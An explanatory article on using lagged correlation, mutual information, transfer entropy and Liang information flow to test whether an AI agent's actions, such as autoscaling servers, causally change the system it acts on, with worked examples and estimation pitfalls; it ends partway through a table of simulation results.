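# Can lagged information-flow measures show that an AI agent's actions change a system when correlation does not?

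## The question and the basic measures

Lagged information-flow measures, which come from the physical sciences, are statistics that compare two records kept over time and estimate how strongly the past of one bears on what happens next in the other. For an AI agent, meaning software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out, the two records are a log of the agent's actions and a series of measurements of the system it acts on. An operator who has both will usually try correlation first, but correlation can be zero even when the actions change the system. Whether an information-flow measure does better depends largely on why the correlation is zero.

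An agent might adjust the number of servers behind a website while a monitor records the site's response times. Bai, Islam and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *ORACL*. A language model receives the current response times and request rates of a group of services, picks a change in the number of running copies or in their processor and memory allowance, and receives the new state after a pause. Google runs a similar agent, AI Operator, on live services. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe it in *AI in SRE*. It works from a catalogue of remedies that includes adding capacity, and after acting it waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. It acts without human approval in minor incidents.

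The action series, A, records the agent's action at each time step. A convenient coding, used in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* (2026), is +1 for adding capacity, −1 for removing it and 0 for no change. The system series, S, records a measured property of the system at each time step, here the response time in milliseconds. One of the service targets in *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices* (2026) is a response within 500 ms for 90% of requests, so a reading above 500 ms can count as "slow".

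The agent's policy is the rule, fixed or partly random, by which it chooses an action from what it observes. A fixed policy can be very simple. One example is the standard scaling rule in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running server software. As Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains, every 15 seconds by default, the rule multiplies the current number of copies of the software by the ratio of measured load to target load and rounds up, so it doubles the copies when the load is twice the target.

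### What "drive" can mean

"Does the agent drive the system?" can be a question about prediction, intervention or size. The prediction question is whether the log of past server changes improves a forecast of the next response time. The intervention question is whether response times would differ if someone set the actions differently. A question about size is, for example, how many milliseconds one more server cuts from the response time.

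An agent's actions can easily predict a change they didn't cause. If an agent adds servers at 8:55 every morning, ahead of the nine o'clock rush, its log predicts a slow site very well, but the rush causes the slowdown. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) objected that researchers were using "information transfer" for both predictive gain and causal effect, and sometimes equating the two. They classified transfer entropy, the subject of the next section, as a measure of predictive gain.

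Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, ranks causal questions on three levels (association, intervention, counterfactual) and holds that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Two records that an operator collected without intervening are on the level of association. They can be used directly for prediction, but they can answer questions about intervention only with added assumptions. Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, give the assumptions for Granger causality, a 1969 test of whether one series' past improves the forecast of another. The test detects real causal links if no hidden factor influences both series and no effect acts within a single time step. The operator of a busy website can seldom be sure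 that either condition holds.

### Correlation and lag

Covariance is the average product of two series' deviations from their means. Correlation divides it by both standard deviations, which puts it between −1 and 1:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(A_t-\bar A)(S_t-\bar S),\qquad r=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(A,S)}{\sigma_A\,\sigma_S}$$

Here $A_t$ and $S_t$ come from the same step, so $r$ is the same-time correlation. The lagged correlation pairs $A_t$ with $S_{t+k}$, the system value $k$ steps later, where $k$ is the lag.

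In a simplified example, an agent controls one spare server and at each step either runs it (1) or does not (0). The server takes one step to start or stop, and the site responds in 400 ms with it and 600 ms without it. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples, are invented.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare server (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Response time in ms (S) | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

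Over steps 1 to 4, the mean action is 0.5 and the mean response time is 500 ms. The products of the deviations are +50, −50, +50 and −50, so the covariance and the same-time correlation are both zero. If we pair each action with the next reading, all four products are −50, so the covariance is −50. Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations, 0.5 and 100, gives a lagged correlation of −1. The actions fully account for the response time, but the same-time correlation does not show this.

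Such delays are common in the field. Bai and colleagues give their agent each service's start-up time so that it can scale slow-starting services early. According to a survey of 60 autoscaling studies, summarised in *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), delayed actions and late measurements are the main unresolved bottlenecks. The analyst also has to choose the longest lag to search. At one step every 15 seconds, a server that takes two minutes to start has its effect at lag 8, so a search that stops at lag 4 will miss it. An effect that arrives in less than one step looks like a same-time link.

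A lagged correlation of −1 does not show how large an effect is. The correlation would still be −1 if the spare server had cut the response time only from 401 ms to 400 ms.

### Entropy and information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone looks at it:

$$H(S)=-\sum_{s}p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A site that is slow half the time has an entropy of 1 bit per reading, while one that is slow a tenth of the time has only 0.47 bits, because guessing "fast" is right 90% of the time. Many papers use the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in nats; one nat is $1/\ln 2\approx 1.443$ bits.

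Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s}p(a,s)\log_2\frac{p(a,s)}{p(a)\,p(s)}=H(S)-H(S\mid A)$$

Here $H(S\mid A)$ is the average entropy left in S once A is known. Suppose the agent runs its spare server half the time, and the next reading is fast with probability 3/4 if the server ran and 1/4 if it did not. Knowing whether the server ran lowers the entropy of the reading from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. The lagged correlation between running the server and a fast reading is 0.5.

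In the table, the same-time pairs are (1, 600), (1, 400), (0, 400) and (0, 600), once each. If we take those four pairs as the whole distribution, the action and the reading are independent, so their same-time mutual information is 0 bits. At lag 1 it is 1 bit. Adding the lag revealed the dependence in this example, and lagged correlation was enough to detect it, so switching from correlation to mutual information added nothing.

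Mutual information improves on correlation only when a straight line misses the relation. Suppose the agent chooses −1, 0 and +1 equally often, and any change in the number of servers, up or down, forces a reshuffling of traffic that raises the next reading from 400 ms to 600 ms. The lagged correlation is exactly zero, because the slow readings after −1 offset the slow readings after +1. The lagged mutual information is 0.92 bits, the full entropy of S. This advantage over correlation is separate from the advantage of using a lag, and comparing same-time correlation with a lagged information measure mixes the two.

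Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(A;S)=I(S;A)$. Only the time order of the pairs suggests a direction, and time order alone is weak evidence. For example, the agent that anticipates the morning rush acts before the rush without causing it.

Conditional mutual information asks what A adds about S when some third quantity Z is already known:

$$I(A;S\mid Z)=H(S\mid Z)-H(S\mid A,Z)$$

Conditional mutual information can be larger than plain mutual information. Suppose the spare server speeds the site up when visitors mostly read pages and slows it down when they mostly post, because every server must then copy every post. If each kind of traffic fills half the steps, independently of what the agent does, the action gives 0 bits about the next reading on its own and 1 bit when the kind of traffic is known. Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information in which Z is the system's own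 past, while Liang information flow starts from the rate at which the entropy of S changes.

### Confounding, feedback and intervention

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the actions and the system. Suppose traffic is heavy half the time. In heavy traffic, the agent adds a server with probability 3/4, and the next reading is slow with probability 3/4; in light traffic, both probabilities are 1/4. Suppose the extra server has no effect because the real bottleneck is a database. Additions and slow readings still have a lagged correlation of +0.25 and share 0.046 bits of information. Neither the lag nor the information measure prevents this error. Conditioning on traffic reduces the shared information to 0 bits, but that requires a monitor that records traffic.

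Feedback occurs when the agent's actions depend on the system they change, as they do for almost any useful agent. The baseline rule in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling* adds capacity when processor use passes 70% and removes it below 40%, so additions cluster in busy periods. The resulting correlation between additions and response time can have the wrong sign even at the right lag. Suppose an added server lowers response time from 700 ms to 600 ms, but response time is 400 ms in quiet periods with no action. Readings after an addition are then higher than readings after no action, and the agent appears to slow the site. Comparing each reading with the one before it corrects the error in this case. Camps-Valls and colleagues point out that feedback need not create a cycle in a causal diagram, because causes do not run backwards in time. Response time at one step influences the action,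 which influences response time at the next step.

An intervention, written $do(A=a)$, sets an action from outside, so that it no longer depends on the system. Camps-Valls and colleagues define it as fixing a variable's value in place of the rule that normally produces it and leaving everything else unchanged. In the database example, the site is slow after 62.5% of the steps in which the agent chose to add a server and after 37.5% of the others. If the operator instead forces or forbids additions whatever the traffic, the figure is 50% in both cases, so traffic accounts for the entire 25-point gap in the log. *Directed Information* (2026) draws the same distinction between observed dependence and the effect of an intervention.

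### Faithfulness

The reasoning so far infers cause from dependence. Inferring the absence of a cause from the absence of dependence requires a separate assumption, called faithfulness, that a causal link produces a statistical dependence. The stricter definition used in causal-discovery research is that the data contain no independences except those implied by the structure of the causal graph.

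The standard counterexample has two causal paths that cancel. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the algebra, which carries over to the server example if each added server also opens connections $C$ to a shared database:

$$C=\alpha A+\varepsilon_C,\qquad S=\beta C-\alpha\beta A+\varepsilon_S$$

With 20 connections per server and 2 ms of delay per connection, each new server adds 40 ms to the response time through the database. If it also cuts 40 ms by sharing the load, substituting the first equation into the second gives $S=\beta\varepsilon_C+\varepsilon_S$, which doesn't contain the action. An operator might fairly reply that nothing was missed, since forcing the agent to add servers would not change the response time either.

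It is more troublesome when the action cancels the effect of whatever prompted it. Suppose a surge in traffic would add 200 ms to the response time, and the agent always adds enough servers in time to remove exactly 200 ms. The monitor then reads 450 ms at every step. S has no entropy, so the actions share no information with it at any lag. Yet if someone switched the agent off, the response time would swing by 200 ms. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) likewise counts it as a violation of faithfulness when two variables are independent but setting one would still shift the average of the other. It also calls path cancellations a long-standing obstacle.

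Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that exact cancellation in linear models requires parameter values so special that a random draw would almost never produce them. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that the parameters of real systems are not drawn at random. Organisms that keep a steady internal state survive because their mechanisms balance, so balanced values are far more common than the proof suggests. This argument seems even stronger for an autoscaler, which engineers tune to hold a target. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that self-regulating systems violate faithfulness and should be widespread, but he distinguishes them from cases of cancelling paths and does not think they prevent causal inference.

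The balance does not have to be exact either. *When Dependence Disappears* gives the example of predators whose effect on their prey changes sign between phases of an ecosystem. In the pooled data the two look nearly independent, and a finite sample is not enough to distinguish near independence from exact independence. A correlation of 0.02 needs about 9,600 independent readings to reach the usual 5% significance level. At one reading every 15 seconds, that is 40 hours of data, and the real figure would usually be higher because successive response times are not independent.

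Conditioning can also hide a cause. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain in which X completely determines Y, and Y influences Z. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z. The same chain applies to an agent whose observations (X) completely determine its action (Y), which then affects the next response time (Z). If the analyst conditions on everything the agent observed, the conditional mutual information between the action and the response time is 0 bits, even when the action has a large effect.

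## Transfer entropy and what an action adds to a forecast

In 1956 the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed a forecasting criterion for influence, and in 1969 the economist Clive Granger turned it into a test based on linear regression. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, state the criterion this way: one series influences another if it improves the forecast beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, expressed the same idea in terms of entropy and called the result transfer entropy. From actions to system, it is

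$$TE_{A\to S}=I\big(S_{t+1};A_t^{(l)}\mid S_t^{(m)}\big)=H\big(S_{t+1}\mid S_t^{(m)}\big)-H\big(S_{t+1}\mid S_t^{(m)},A_t^{(l)}\big)$$

where $S_t^{(m)}$ stands for the last $m$ system readings and $A_t^{(l)}$ for the last $l$ actions. The first entropy is the uncertainty about the next reading for someone who has only the past readings. The second is the uncertainty for someone who also has the action log. Swapping A and S gives the transfer entropy from the system to the agent, which is usually a different number.

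Conditioning on the system's past removes one kind of false alarm. Suppose a site that is slow at one step is slow at the next with probability 0.9, and likewise for fast. An agent posts a warning whenever the site is slow, and the warning has no effect on anything. The warning and the next reading share 0.53 bits, so lagged mutual information suggests an influence. The transfer entropy is 0 bits, because the current reading already contains everything the warning does. (A useful action that the current reading fully determined would score 0 bits too.)

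Schreiber first tested transfer entropy on a simulated ring of 100 chaotic units, each influenced only by the unit before it. He recorded only which half of its range each unit was in. Delayed mutual information between neighbours was consistent with zero in both directions, while transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling and consistent with zero in the other. He also analysed the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient with apnoea and found more transfer from heart to breath than the reverse. But he added that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger, which transfer entropy cannot rule out if the trigger was not recorded.

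### Granger causality as the linear case

Granger's method predicts the next reading with two regressions, one using past readings alone and the other using past readings and past actions. The usual statistic, called Granger causality, is the natural logarithm of the first regression's error variance divided by the second's. Barnett and colleagues proved that if all the series are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed, singly and in combination), this statistic is exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats. For example, if adding past actions cuts the typical forecast error from 50 ms to 40 ms, Granger causality is 0.45 and transfer entropy is 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits.

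For Gaussian data, transfer entropy detects nothing that a regression would miss. Barnett and colleagues point out that nonlinear versions of Granger's test detect nothing more either, because a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process is necessarily linear. It makes sense to run the regression first, since it is easier to estimate, and to use transfer entropy when there is reason to think the effect is nonlinear or changes sign.

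The linear case also shows how far both measures can understate an effect. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compare Granger causality with the direct response, meaning the variance that typical movements of the source produce in the next reading, divided by the noise variance. For one source and one receiver they derive

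$$F^{GC}=F^{\text{response}}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $F^{GC}$ is the relative increase in error variance when the regression omits the source, and $\rho$ is the same-time correlation between source and receiver. When the regression omits the actions, the current reading stands in for them to the extent that the two correlate, and only the remainder counts as the actions' contribution. If $\rho$ is 0.8, 64% of the response drops out. With a response of 1, transfer entropy would be 0.22 bits instead of the 0.5 bits it would be at $\rho=0$.

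In brain scans of ten people, Cattafesta and colleagues found that Granger causality between regions was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned on the receiving region alone, and 73.0% below when they also conditioned on all the other regions. They calculated the response from a linear model fitted to the same scans, so these percentages show the difference between two statistics, not the error against a known truth. Still, an agent that acts on current response times will usually have a $\rho$ well away from zero, and its transfer entropy will not reliably show how strongly it acts.

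### Estimating transfer entropy from a log

The analyst first has to choose the two history lengths. A system history that is too short can make a link appear where none exists. Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, simulated three units in which Z has no influence on X. X depends mostly on Y, and Y depends mostly on where X was a step earlier. With one-step histories, the transfer entropy from Z to X was positive, because Z contained information about an older state of X that X's one-step history left out. For this kind of reason, *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) recommends in general letting the target's history grow without limit.

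An action history that is too short can hide a real link. In the earlier example, the spare server's effect depends on whether visitors mostly read or mostly post. Suppose the kind of traffic stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and the agent runs the server at random, half the time. Transfer entropy is 0 bits with one past action and one past reading, but 0.53 bits with two past actions, because the last reading and the action that preceded it together reveal the recent kind of traffic. Schreiber preferred a single past action because it takes less computation, and many studies still use one step for both histories.

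The lag needs a choice of its own. Wibral, Pampu and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays*, moved the source back in time while leaving the target's history next to the value to be predicted:

$$TE_{A\to S}(k)=I\big(S_{t+k};A_t\mid S_{t+k-1}^{(m)}\big)$$

This version provably identifies the true delay between two coupled systems. The analyst computes it for each lag $k$ and looks for the peak. In the earlier example of a server that takes two minutes to start, the peak should be at lag 8.

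The next step is to estimate the probabilities. If actions and readings each take a few values, or the analyst sorts them into bins, the simplest method is to count how often each combination occurs and put the frequencies into the formula. This "plug-in" estimate is biased upward, because in a finite log unrelated actions will always seem to sharpen the forecast a little. Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, worked out how the estimate behaves in long records when the true value is zero. With $a$ possible readings, $b$ possible actions and histories of length $m$ for both, it follows a chi-squared distribution with

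$$d=(a-1)\,a^{m}\,(b^{m}-1)$$

degrees of freedom, once multiplied by twice the number of samples $N$. The average false value is therefore about $d/2N$ nats. A day of readings every 15 seconds gives 5,760 samples. With five bins for response time, three possible actions and one-step histories, the formula gives a bias of 0.005 bits. Two-step histories raise it to 0.10 bits. Three-step histories would need 13,000 parameters, more than there are samples, and the formula no longer applies.

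Simulations also show that the problem is large in short records. In *Transfer entropy for finite data*, Kirkley (2025) generated pairs of two-valued series and scrambled them until they were unrelated. With three-step histories, the plug-in estimate was about 35% of its maximum in records of 100 steps and about 5% in records of 1,000.

A common correction is to shuffle the source series many times, recompute transfer entropy each time, and subtract the average from the original value. Marschinski and Kantz introduced this as "effective transfer entropy" in *Analysing the information flow between financial time series* (2002), after finding that they could not judge the significance of their raw values for the Dow Jones and the German DAX index. With the correction, they confirmed a transfer between the two indices at a one-minute scale. The shuffled values can also be used to test significance.

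Kirkley's alternative needs no shuffling. It treats transfer entropy as the number of bits the source saves in transmitting the next readings, and subtracts the bits needed to describe the table of counts. The result is negative when the table takes more bits to describe than the source saves. On a month of hourly air-quality readings from 18 stations in Hong Kong, the standard estimate with a 5% significance test produced 93 links between stations, a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests left 32, and Kirkley's version left 20. Nobody knows the true number, so the comparison mainly shows how much the result depends on the correction.

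Binning also throws away detail, and Barnett and colleagues warn that estimates based on it often fail to converge to the right value for continuous data. *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis* (2026) uses a popular replacement, which Kraskov and co-workers devised in 2004 and Frenzel and Pompe later extended to conditional mutual information. Each time step becomes a point whose coordinates are the next reading, the past actions and the past readings. The estimator finds the distance from that point to its fourth-nearest neighbour, then counts the points within the same distance when it ignores some of the coordinates:

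$$\widehat{TE}=\psi(4)-\big\langle\psi(n_{S}+1)+\psi(n_{A}+1)-\psi(n_{0}+1)\big\rangle$$

Here $n_S$ counts points that are close in past readings and next reading, $n_A$ those close in past readings and past actions, and $n_0$ those close in past readings alone. The digamma function $\psi$ is close to a logarithm, and the angle brackets denote an average over time steps. The method in effect uses small bins where data are dense and large ones where they are sparse. It assumes continuous quantities, but an action coded −1, 0 or +1 is discrete, so many distances between actions are exactly zero. For such logs, counting is safer unless the analyst has an estimator made for mixed data.

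Neural estimators replace the counts with a trained network. Typically the network learns to distinguish real combinations of past and next values from scrambled ones, and how well it does this gives an estimate of the dependence. One example is ITENE, the "intrinsic transfer entropy neural estimator" of 2019, which *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) lists among its references. Such networks can handle histories too long for a table of counts, but training choices can change the estimate, and an agent's log may be too short to train one.

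### Normalised transfer entropy

A transfer entropy of 0.2 bits is a lot if the next reading had only 0.25 bits of uncertainty left, and little if it had 3. Normalised transfer entropy divides by that remaining uncertainty. Its users generally trace it to Gourévitch and Eggermont (2007), in *Evaluating information transfer between auditory cortical neurons*. A later brain study, *Connectivity Analysis Using Functional Brain Networks to Evaluate Cognitive Activity*, uses a form that also subtracts the shuffled average:

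$$NTE_{A\to S}=\frac{TE_{A\to S}-\langle TE_{A_{\text{shuffled}}\to S}\rangle}{H\big(S_{t+1}\mid S_t^{(m)}\big)}$$

The result is the share of the system's remaining unpredictability that the action log removes. Without the subtraction, it lies between 0 and 1. Kirkley notes that it is 1 when past readings and past actions together determine the next reading, and 0 when past readings already determine the action. It is also 0 when the action adds nothing to the forecast.

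*The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19* divides in this way to compare several input signals as predictors of one output. For a single output and a fixed history, the divisor is the same for every input, so dividing does not change the ranking. The division matters more when an operator compares an agent's influence on two different systems.

A share of 40% does not mean that the agent causes 40% of what the site does. A spare server that cuts response time from 401 ms to 400 ms has a share of 100% if the agent runs it at random and nothing else varies. The shares of several sources also need not add up to 100%.

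For continuous readings, the share also depends on bin width. Schreiber showed that as bins get finer, the divisor (the entropy of the next reading given its past) generally grows without limit, while transfer entropy settles at a finite value if the coupling is noisy. Once the bins are fine, halving their width adds about 1 bit to the divisor. If transfer entropy is 0.3 bits and the divisor is 3 bits, the share is 10%. Halving the bin width raises the divisor to about 4 bits and lowers the share to about 7.5%, although the agent and the site are the same. Shares from two studies are comparable only if both used the same bins.

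### An agent that flips a setting

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) criticizes transfer entropy, but it also contains the clearest case in which transfer entropy succeeds and correlation fails. It defines two series of zeros and ones. The next value of one series is the exclusive OR (XOR) of both series' current values, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal.

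In terms of an agent, S is a setting that is on (1) or off (0), such as a maintenance mode. The agent's only command flips it. If A is 1, the setting changes; if A is 0, it stays as it was:

$$S_{t+1}=A_t\oplus S_t$$

Suppose the agent decides at random whether to flip the setting, without looking at it. Half the flips turn the setting on and half turn it off, so knowing that a flip took place doesn't help predict whether the setting is now on. The correlation between A and S is zero at every lag, and so is the mutual information between any single action and any single value of the setting. But anyone who knows both the current setting and the action can predict the next setting perfectly.

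James and colleagues calculate the case in which the agent flips half the time. The current setting alone then gives no help with the next one, the action removes all the uncertainty, and transfer entropy is 1 bit. For an agent that flips with some other probability $q$, the same reasoning gives

$$TE_{A\to S}=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

| How often the agent flips | Correlation of A with S, any lag | Transfer entropy | Normalised | Correlation of A with the absolute change in S |
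|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of steps | 0 | 1 bit | 100% | 1 |
| 5% of steps | 0 | 0.29 bits | 100% | 1 |
| 1% of steps | 0 | 0.08 bits | 100% | 1 |

Each flip has the same effect in all three rows. Transfer entropy in bits falls because a setting that rarely changes is easy to predict without the log, so the log adds less information. An operator who used bits to compare a busy agent with a quiet one would wrongly conclude that each of the quiet agent's actions had less effect on the system. The normalised value avoids that mistake here because the remaining uncertainty shrinks by the same factor as the transfer entropy.

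The last column shows the absolute change, $|S_{t+1}-S_t|$, which is 1 when the setting changed and 0 when it did not, so it is identical to A. An operator whose dashboard counted changes of the setting, and not just whether it was on, would therefore find the link with ordinary correlation. Splitting the log by the current setting also works, because the correlation between A and the next setting is +1 when the setting was off and −1 when it was on. Transfer entropy finds the link without anyone having to guess beforehand that changes were the thing to measure. That is useful when an agent has hundreds of settings to act on, but if the operator knows what the command does, using the better metric takes less work.

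### Information that two series hold jointly

James and colleagues built this example to argue that the 1 bit comes from both series together, not from the actions alone. The past of A does not help predict the next setting by itself, and neither does the past of S. Transfer entropy attributes the bit to A because it conditions on the past of S, but if we conditioned on the past of A instead, the whole bit would seem to come from S. In their view, it is wrong to say that the bit flowed from one series to the other.

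They trace the error to the common view that conditioning only subtracts information. Conditioning on the system's past removes information that the actions and past readings both carry, but it also adds information available only when the two are combined, often called synergy. Transfer entropy is therefore the sum of the information the actions provide on their own and this synergy, and the total does not show how much comes from each.

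James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, and object only to calling it a flow. The result of 1 bit correctly suggests that the agent's commands change the setting, since forcing a flip changes the setting every time. The criticism is a bigger problem for claims about the amount or origin of information, such as "most of the information in this system comes from the agent".

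Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, propose that two inputs can count as a cause together when neither does alone. Under their definition, a series is a cause only if it carries information about the target whichever set of other series one conditions on, including none. In a pure XOR, neither input meets this condition, but the pair does. Whether an input counts as a cause depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the mechanism. In one of their cases, the second input is 1 for 80% of the time instead of half. The first input then carries 0.28 bits about the output on its own and counts as a cause, although the rule connecting them has not changed.

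They also point out that an intervention can have the same difficulty. If the second input of an XOR is a fair coin, the output is 1 half the time whether the first input is set to 0 or 1. Similarly, an operator who forced the agent's flips at random and compared only how often the setting was on afterwards would see no difference. The experiment works if the operator also records the setting before each flip.

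### Conditioning on other series

A second example from James and colleagues goes the other way. Two independent series of coin tosses, X and Y, jointly determine a third:

$$Z_{t+1}=X_t\oplus Y_t$$

The past of Z no longer affects its next value. The transfer entropies from X to Z and from Y to Z are both 0 bits, and every pair of series is independent. An analyst who tested each source against Z separately would find no dependence, even though the two sources together determine Z completely. The spare server that helps readers and hurts posters has this structure if the kind of traffic changes at random from step to step. Two agents whose commands cancel when both act at once could have it too.

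Causation entropy, which Sun and Bollt introduced, adds other series to the condition. For an action series A, a system series S and a third series W, it is

$$C_{A\to S\mid (S,W)}=H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,W_t)-H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,W_t,A_t)$$

Many papers call the same quantity conditional transfer entropy. In the three-series example, conditioning on Y raises the value for X from 0 bits to 1 bit, which reveals the hidden influence. Conditioning on a recorded confounder W, such as traffic, can also remove a false link.

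Sun and Bollt aimed to separate direct links from indirect ones. They simulated a chain in which Z drives Y and Y drives X. Transfer entropy from Z to X was positive, but causation entropy, which conditions on Y, was close to zero. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives a similar result for branching networks of Gaussian variables, where unconditioned transfer entropy adds many false links.

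Those extra links are errors to someone mapping a network, but an operator may want them. If an agent changes the number of database connections, and the connections change the response time, then the agent does affect the response time. Conditioning on the number of connections would lower the agent's transfer entropy, possibly to zero, and hide that effect. The operator should therefore condition on traffic but not on anything the agent acts through, and has to know which variables are which because the formula treats them alike.

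Causation entropy does not solve the attribution problem. In the three-series example, it gives 1 bit from X and 1 bit from Y, but Z has only 1 bit of entropy, so the two sources' shares of the uncertainty add up to 200%. It also requires a log of every series that matters, and each added series multiplies the number of combinations to count, which raises the small-sample bias.

Trying every possible condition is seldom feasible, so Sun and Bollt propose a search that starts with the series carrying the most information about the target on its own, then adds others one at a time until the gain falls below a threshold. Kořenek and colleagues note that searches which start from single predictors may stop before they reach a joint effect. In the XOR case, every single series scores zero at the first step, so the search ends without adding X or Y to the condition and misses their joint effect.

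## Liang's information flow and its normalised form

Liang information flow measures how much the actions contribute to the rate of change of the entropy of S, whereas transfer entropy measures how much they improve forecasts of S. San Liang and Richard Kleeman introduced it in 2005, in work that grew out of research on atmospheric predictability. *Quantitative causality, causality-guided scientific discovery, and causal machine learning* (Liang, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes it as a rigorous measure of causation and lists uses in climate science, finance and neuroscience.

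### Splitting the change in entropy

If a thousand identical copies of the website start with slightly different response times, the spread of those times has an entropy that changes as the copies run. If the site recovers from slowdowns on its own, the response times converge and the entropy falls. Random disturbances push them apart and raise the entropy, while the agent's actions can raise or lower it.

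*Causality between time series* (2014) defines the information flow from the agent's actions (A) to the system (S) as the rate of change of S's entropy minus the same rate with A's effect removed. Liang removes that effect by treating A as a constant while S evolves for a vanishingly short time. In the paper, a positive flow means that A makes S more uncertain, and a negative flow means that A makes S less uncertain.

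In symbols, suppose that S changes according to

$$dS=F_S(S,A)\,dt+b\,dW$$

where $F_S$ is the rate at which S tends to change given the current reading and action, $dW$ is a random disturbance without memory, and $b$ is its strength. For two variables, Liang (2015), in *Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio*, obtains

$$T_{A\to S}=-E\left[\frac{1}{\rho_S}\frac{\partial(F_S\,\rho_S)}{\partial S}\right]+\frac12E\left[\frac{1}{\rho_S}\frac{\partial^2(b^2\rho_S)}{\partial S^2}\right]$$

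in nats per unit time. Here $\rho_S$ is the probability density of S, and $E$ is an average over S and A. The second term disappears unless the actions change the strength of the disturbances. Liang also proves that the flow is zero if neither $F_S$ nor $b$ depends on A, and calls this the property of causality (in later papers, the principle of nil causality).

The formula becomes much simpler if the system is linear, with $F_S=f+a_{SS}S+a_{SA}A$, constant $b$ and Gaussian variables. The three contributions to the entropy of S are then

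$$\text{own dynamics}=a_{SS},\qquad \text{noise}=\frac{b^2}{2\,\mathrm{var}(S)},\qquad T_{A\to S}=a_{SA}\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(S,A)}{\mathrm{var}(S)}$$

The coefficient $a_{SA}$ is how much one unit of action changes S per step. The fraction after it is the slope of the best-fit line for predicting the current action from the current reading. Suppose each extra server lowers the response time by 20 ms per step, and the agent runs on average one more server for every 100 ms of extra response time. The flow is then −20 × 0.01 = −0.2 nats per step. It is negative because the agent counteracts larger deviations more strongly, which narrows the spread of response times. Transfer entropy is never negative, so it can't show whether an agent steadies a system or unsettles it.

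### Estimating the flow from two records

An operator doesn't know $F_S$ or $\rho_S$, but the linear version needs only covariances. If $C$ stands for a sample covariance and $dS$ for the change in S per unit time, usually the next reading minus the current one, the estimate is

$$\hat T_{A\to S}=\frac{C_{SS}\,C_{SA}\,C_{A,dS}-C_{SA}^2\,C_{S,dS}}{C_{SS}^2\,C_{AA}-C_{SS}\,C_{SA}^2}=\frac{C_{SA}}{C_{SS}}\times\frac{C_{SS}\,C_{A,dS}-C_{SA}\,C_{S,dS}}{C_{SS}\,C_{AA}-C_{SA}^2}$$

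The last factor is the coefficient of A in an ordinary regression of the change in S on the current S and A. Granger's test checks the same coefficient when it uses one past reading and one past action. *Normalized multivariate time series causality analysis and causal graph reconstruction* (Liang, 2021) gives the standard error of the flow as the standard error of this coefficient times the ratio $C_{SA}/C_{SS}$. Dividing the flow by its standard error cancels the ratio, so the flow is significant exactly when the regression coefficient is.

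Liang and colleagues promote the estimator partly for its speed. On a laptop, it computed all 870 directed links among 30 series in under a second, while they say a Matlab function for Granger's test takes more than 17 days. A Granger test with one lag needs the same kind of regression, so most of the difference probably comes from the software and its settings.

Applied studies often use this linear estimator instead of the general formula. *Causal structures of turbulent skin-friction drag in wall-bounded turbulent flows* (2026), for example, uses the two-variable version. The estimator also assumes that disturbances have no memory. Surges of web traffic violate this assumption because they usually last longer than one step. *A Liang-Kleeman Causality Analysis based on Linear Inverse Modeling* (2024) shows that the linear formula still holds for disturbances with memory, but the covariances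 must then include the disturbances themselves, which for a website would mean recording the traffic.

### Liang's test and the normaliser

A flow of 0.15 nats per step is hard to judge on its own. Liang (2019), in *Normalizing the causality between time series*, a paper first published in 2015, examined the problem with two simulated series. With the names used here, they are

$$S_{t+1}=0.1+0.5\,S_t+\alpha A_t+e_t,\qquad A_{t+1}=0.7+0.6\,A_t+\beta S_t+e'_t$$

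where $e$ and $e'$ are independent standard normal noise. The flows below are in nats per step, with 90% margins of error.

| Coupling α, β | Steps | Flow A→S | Flow S→A | Share A→S | Share S→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 80,000 | 0.1481 ± 0.0015 | −0.0002 ± 0.0015 | 17% | −0.03% |
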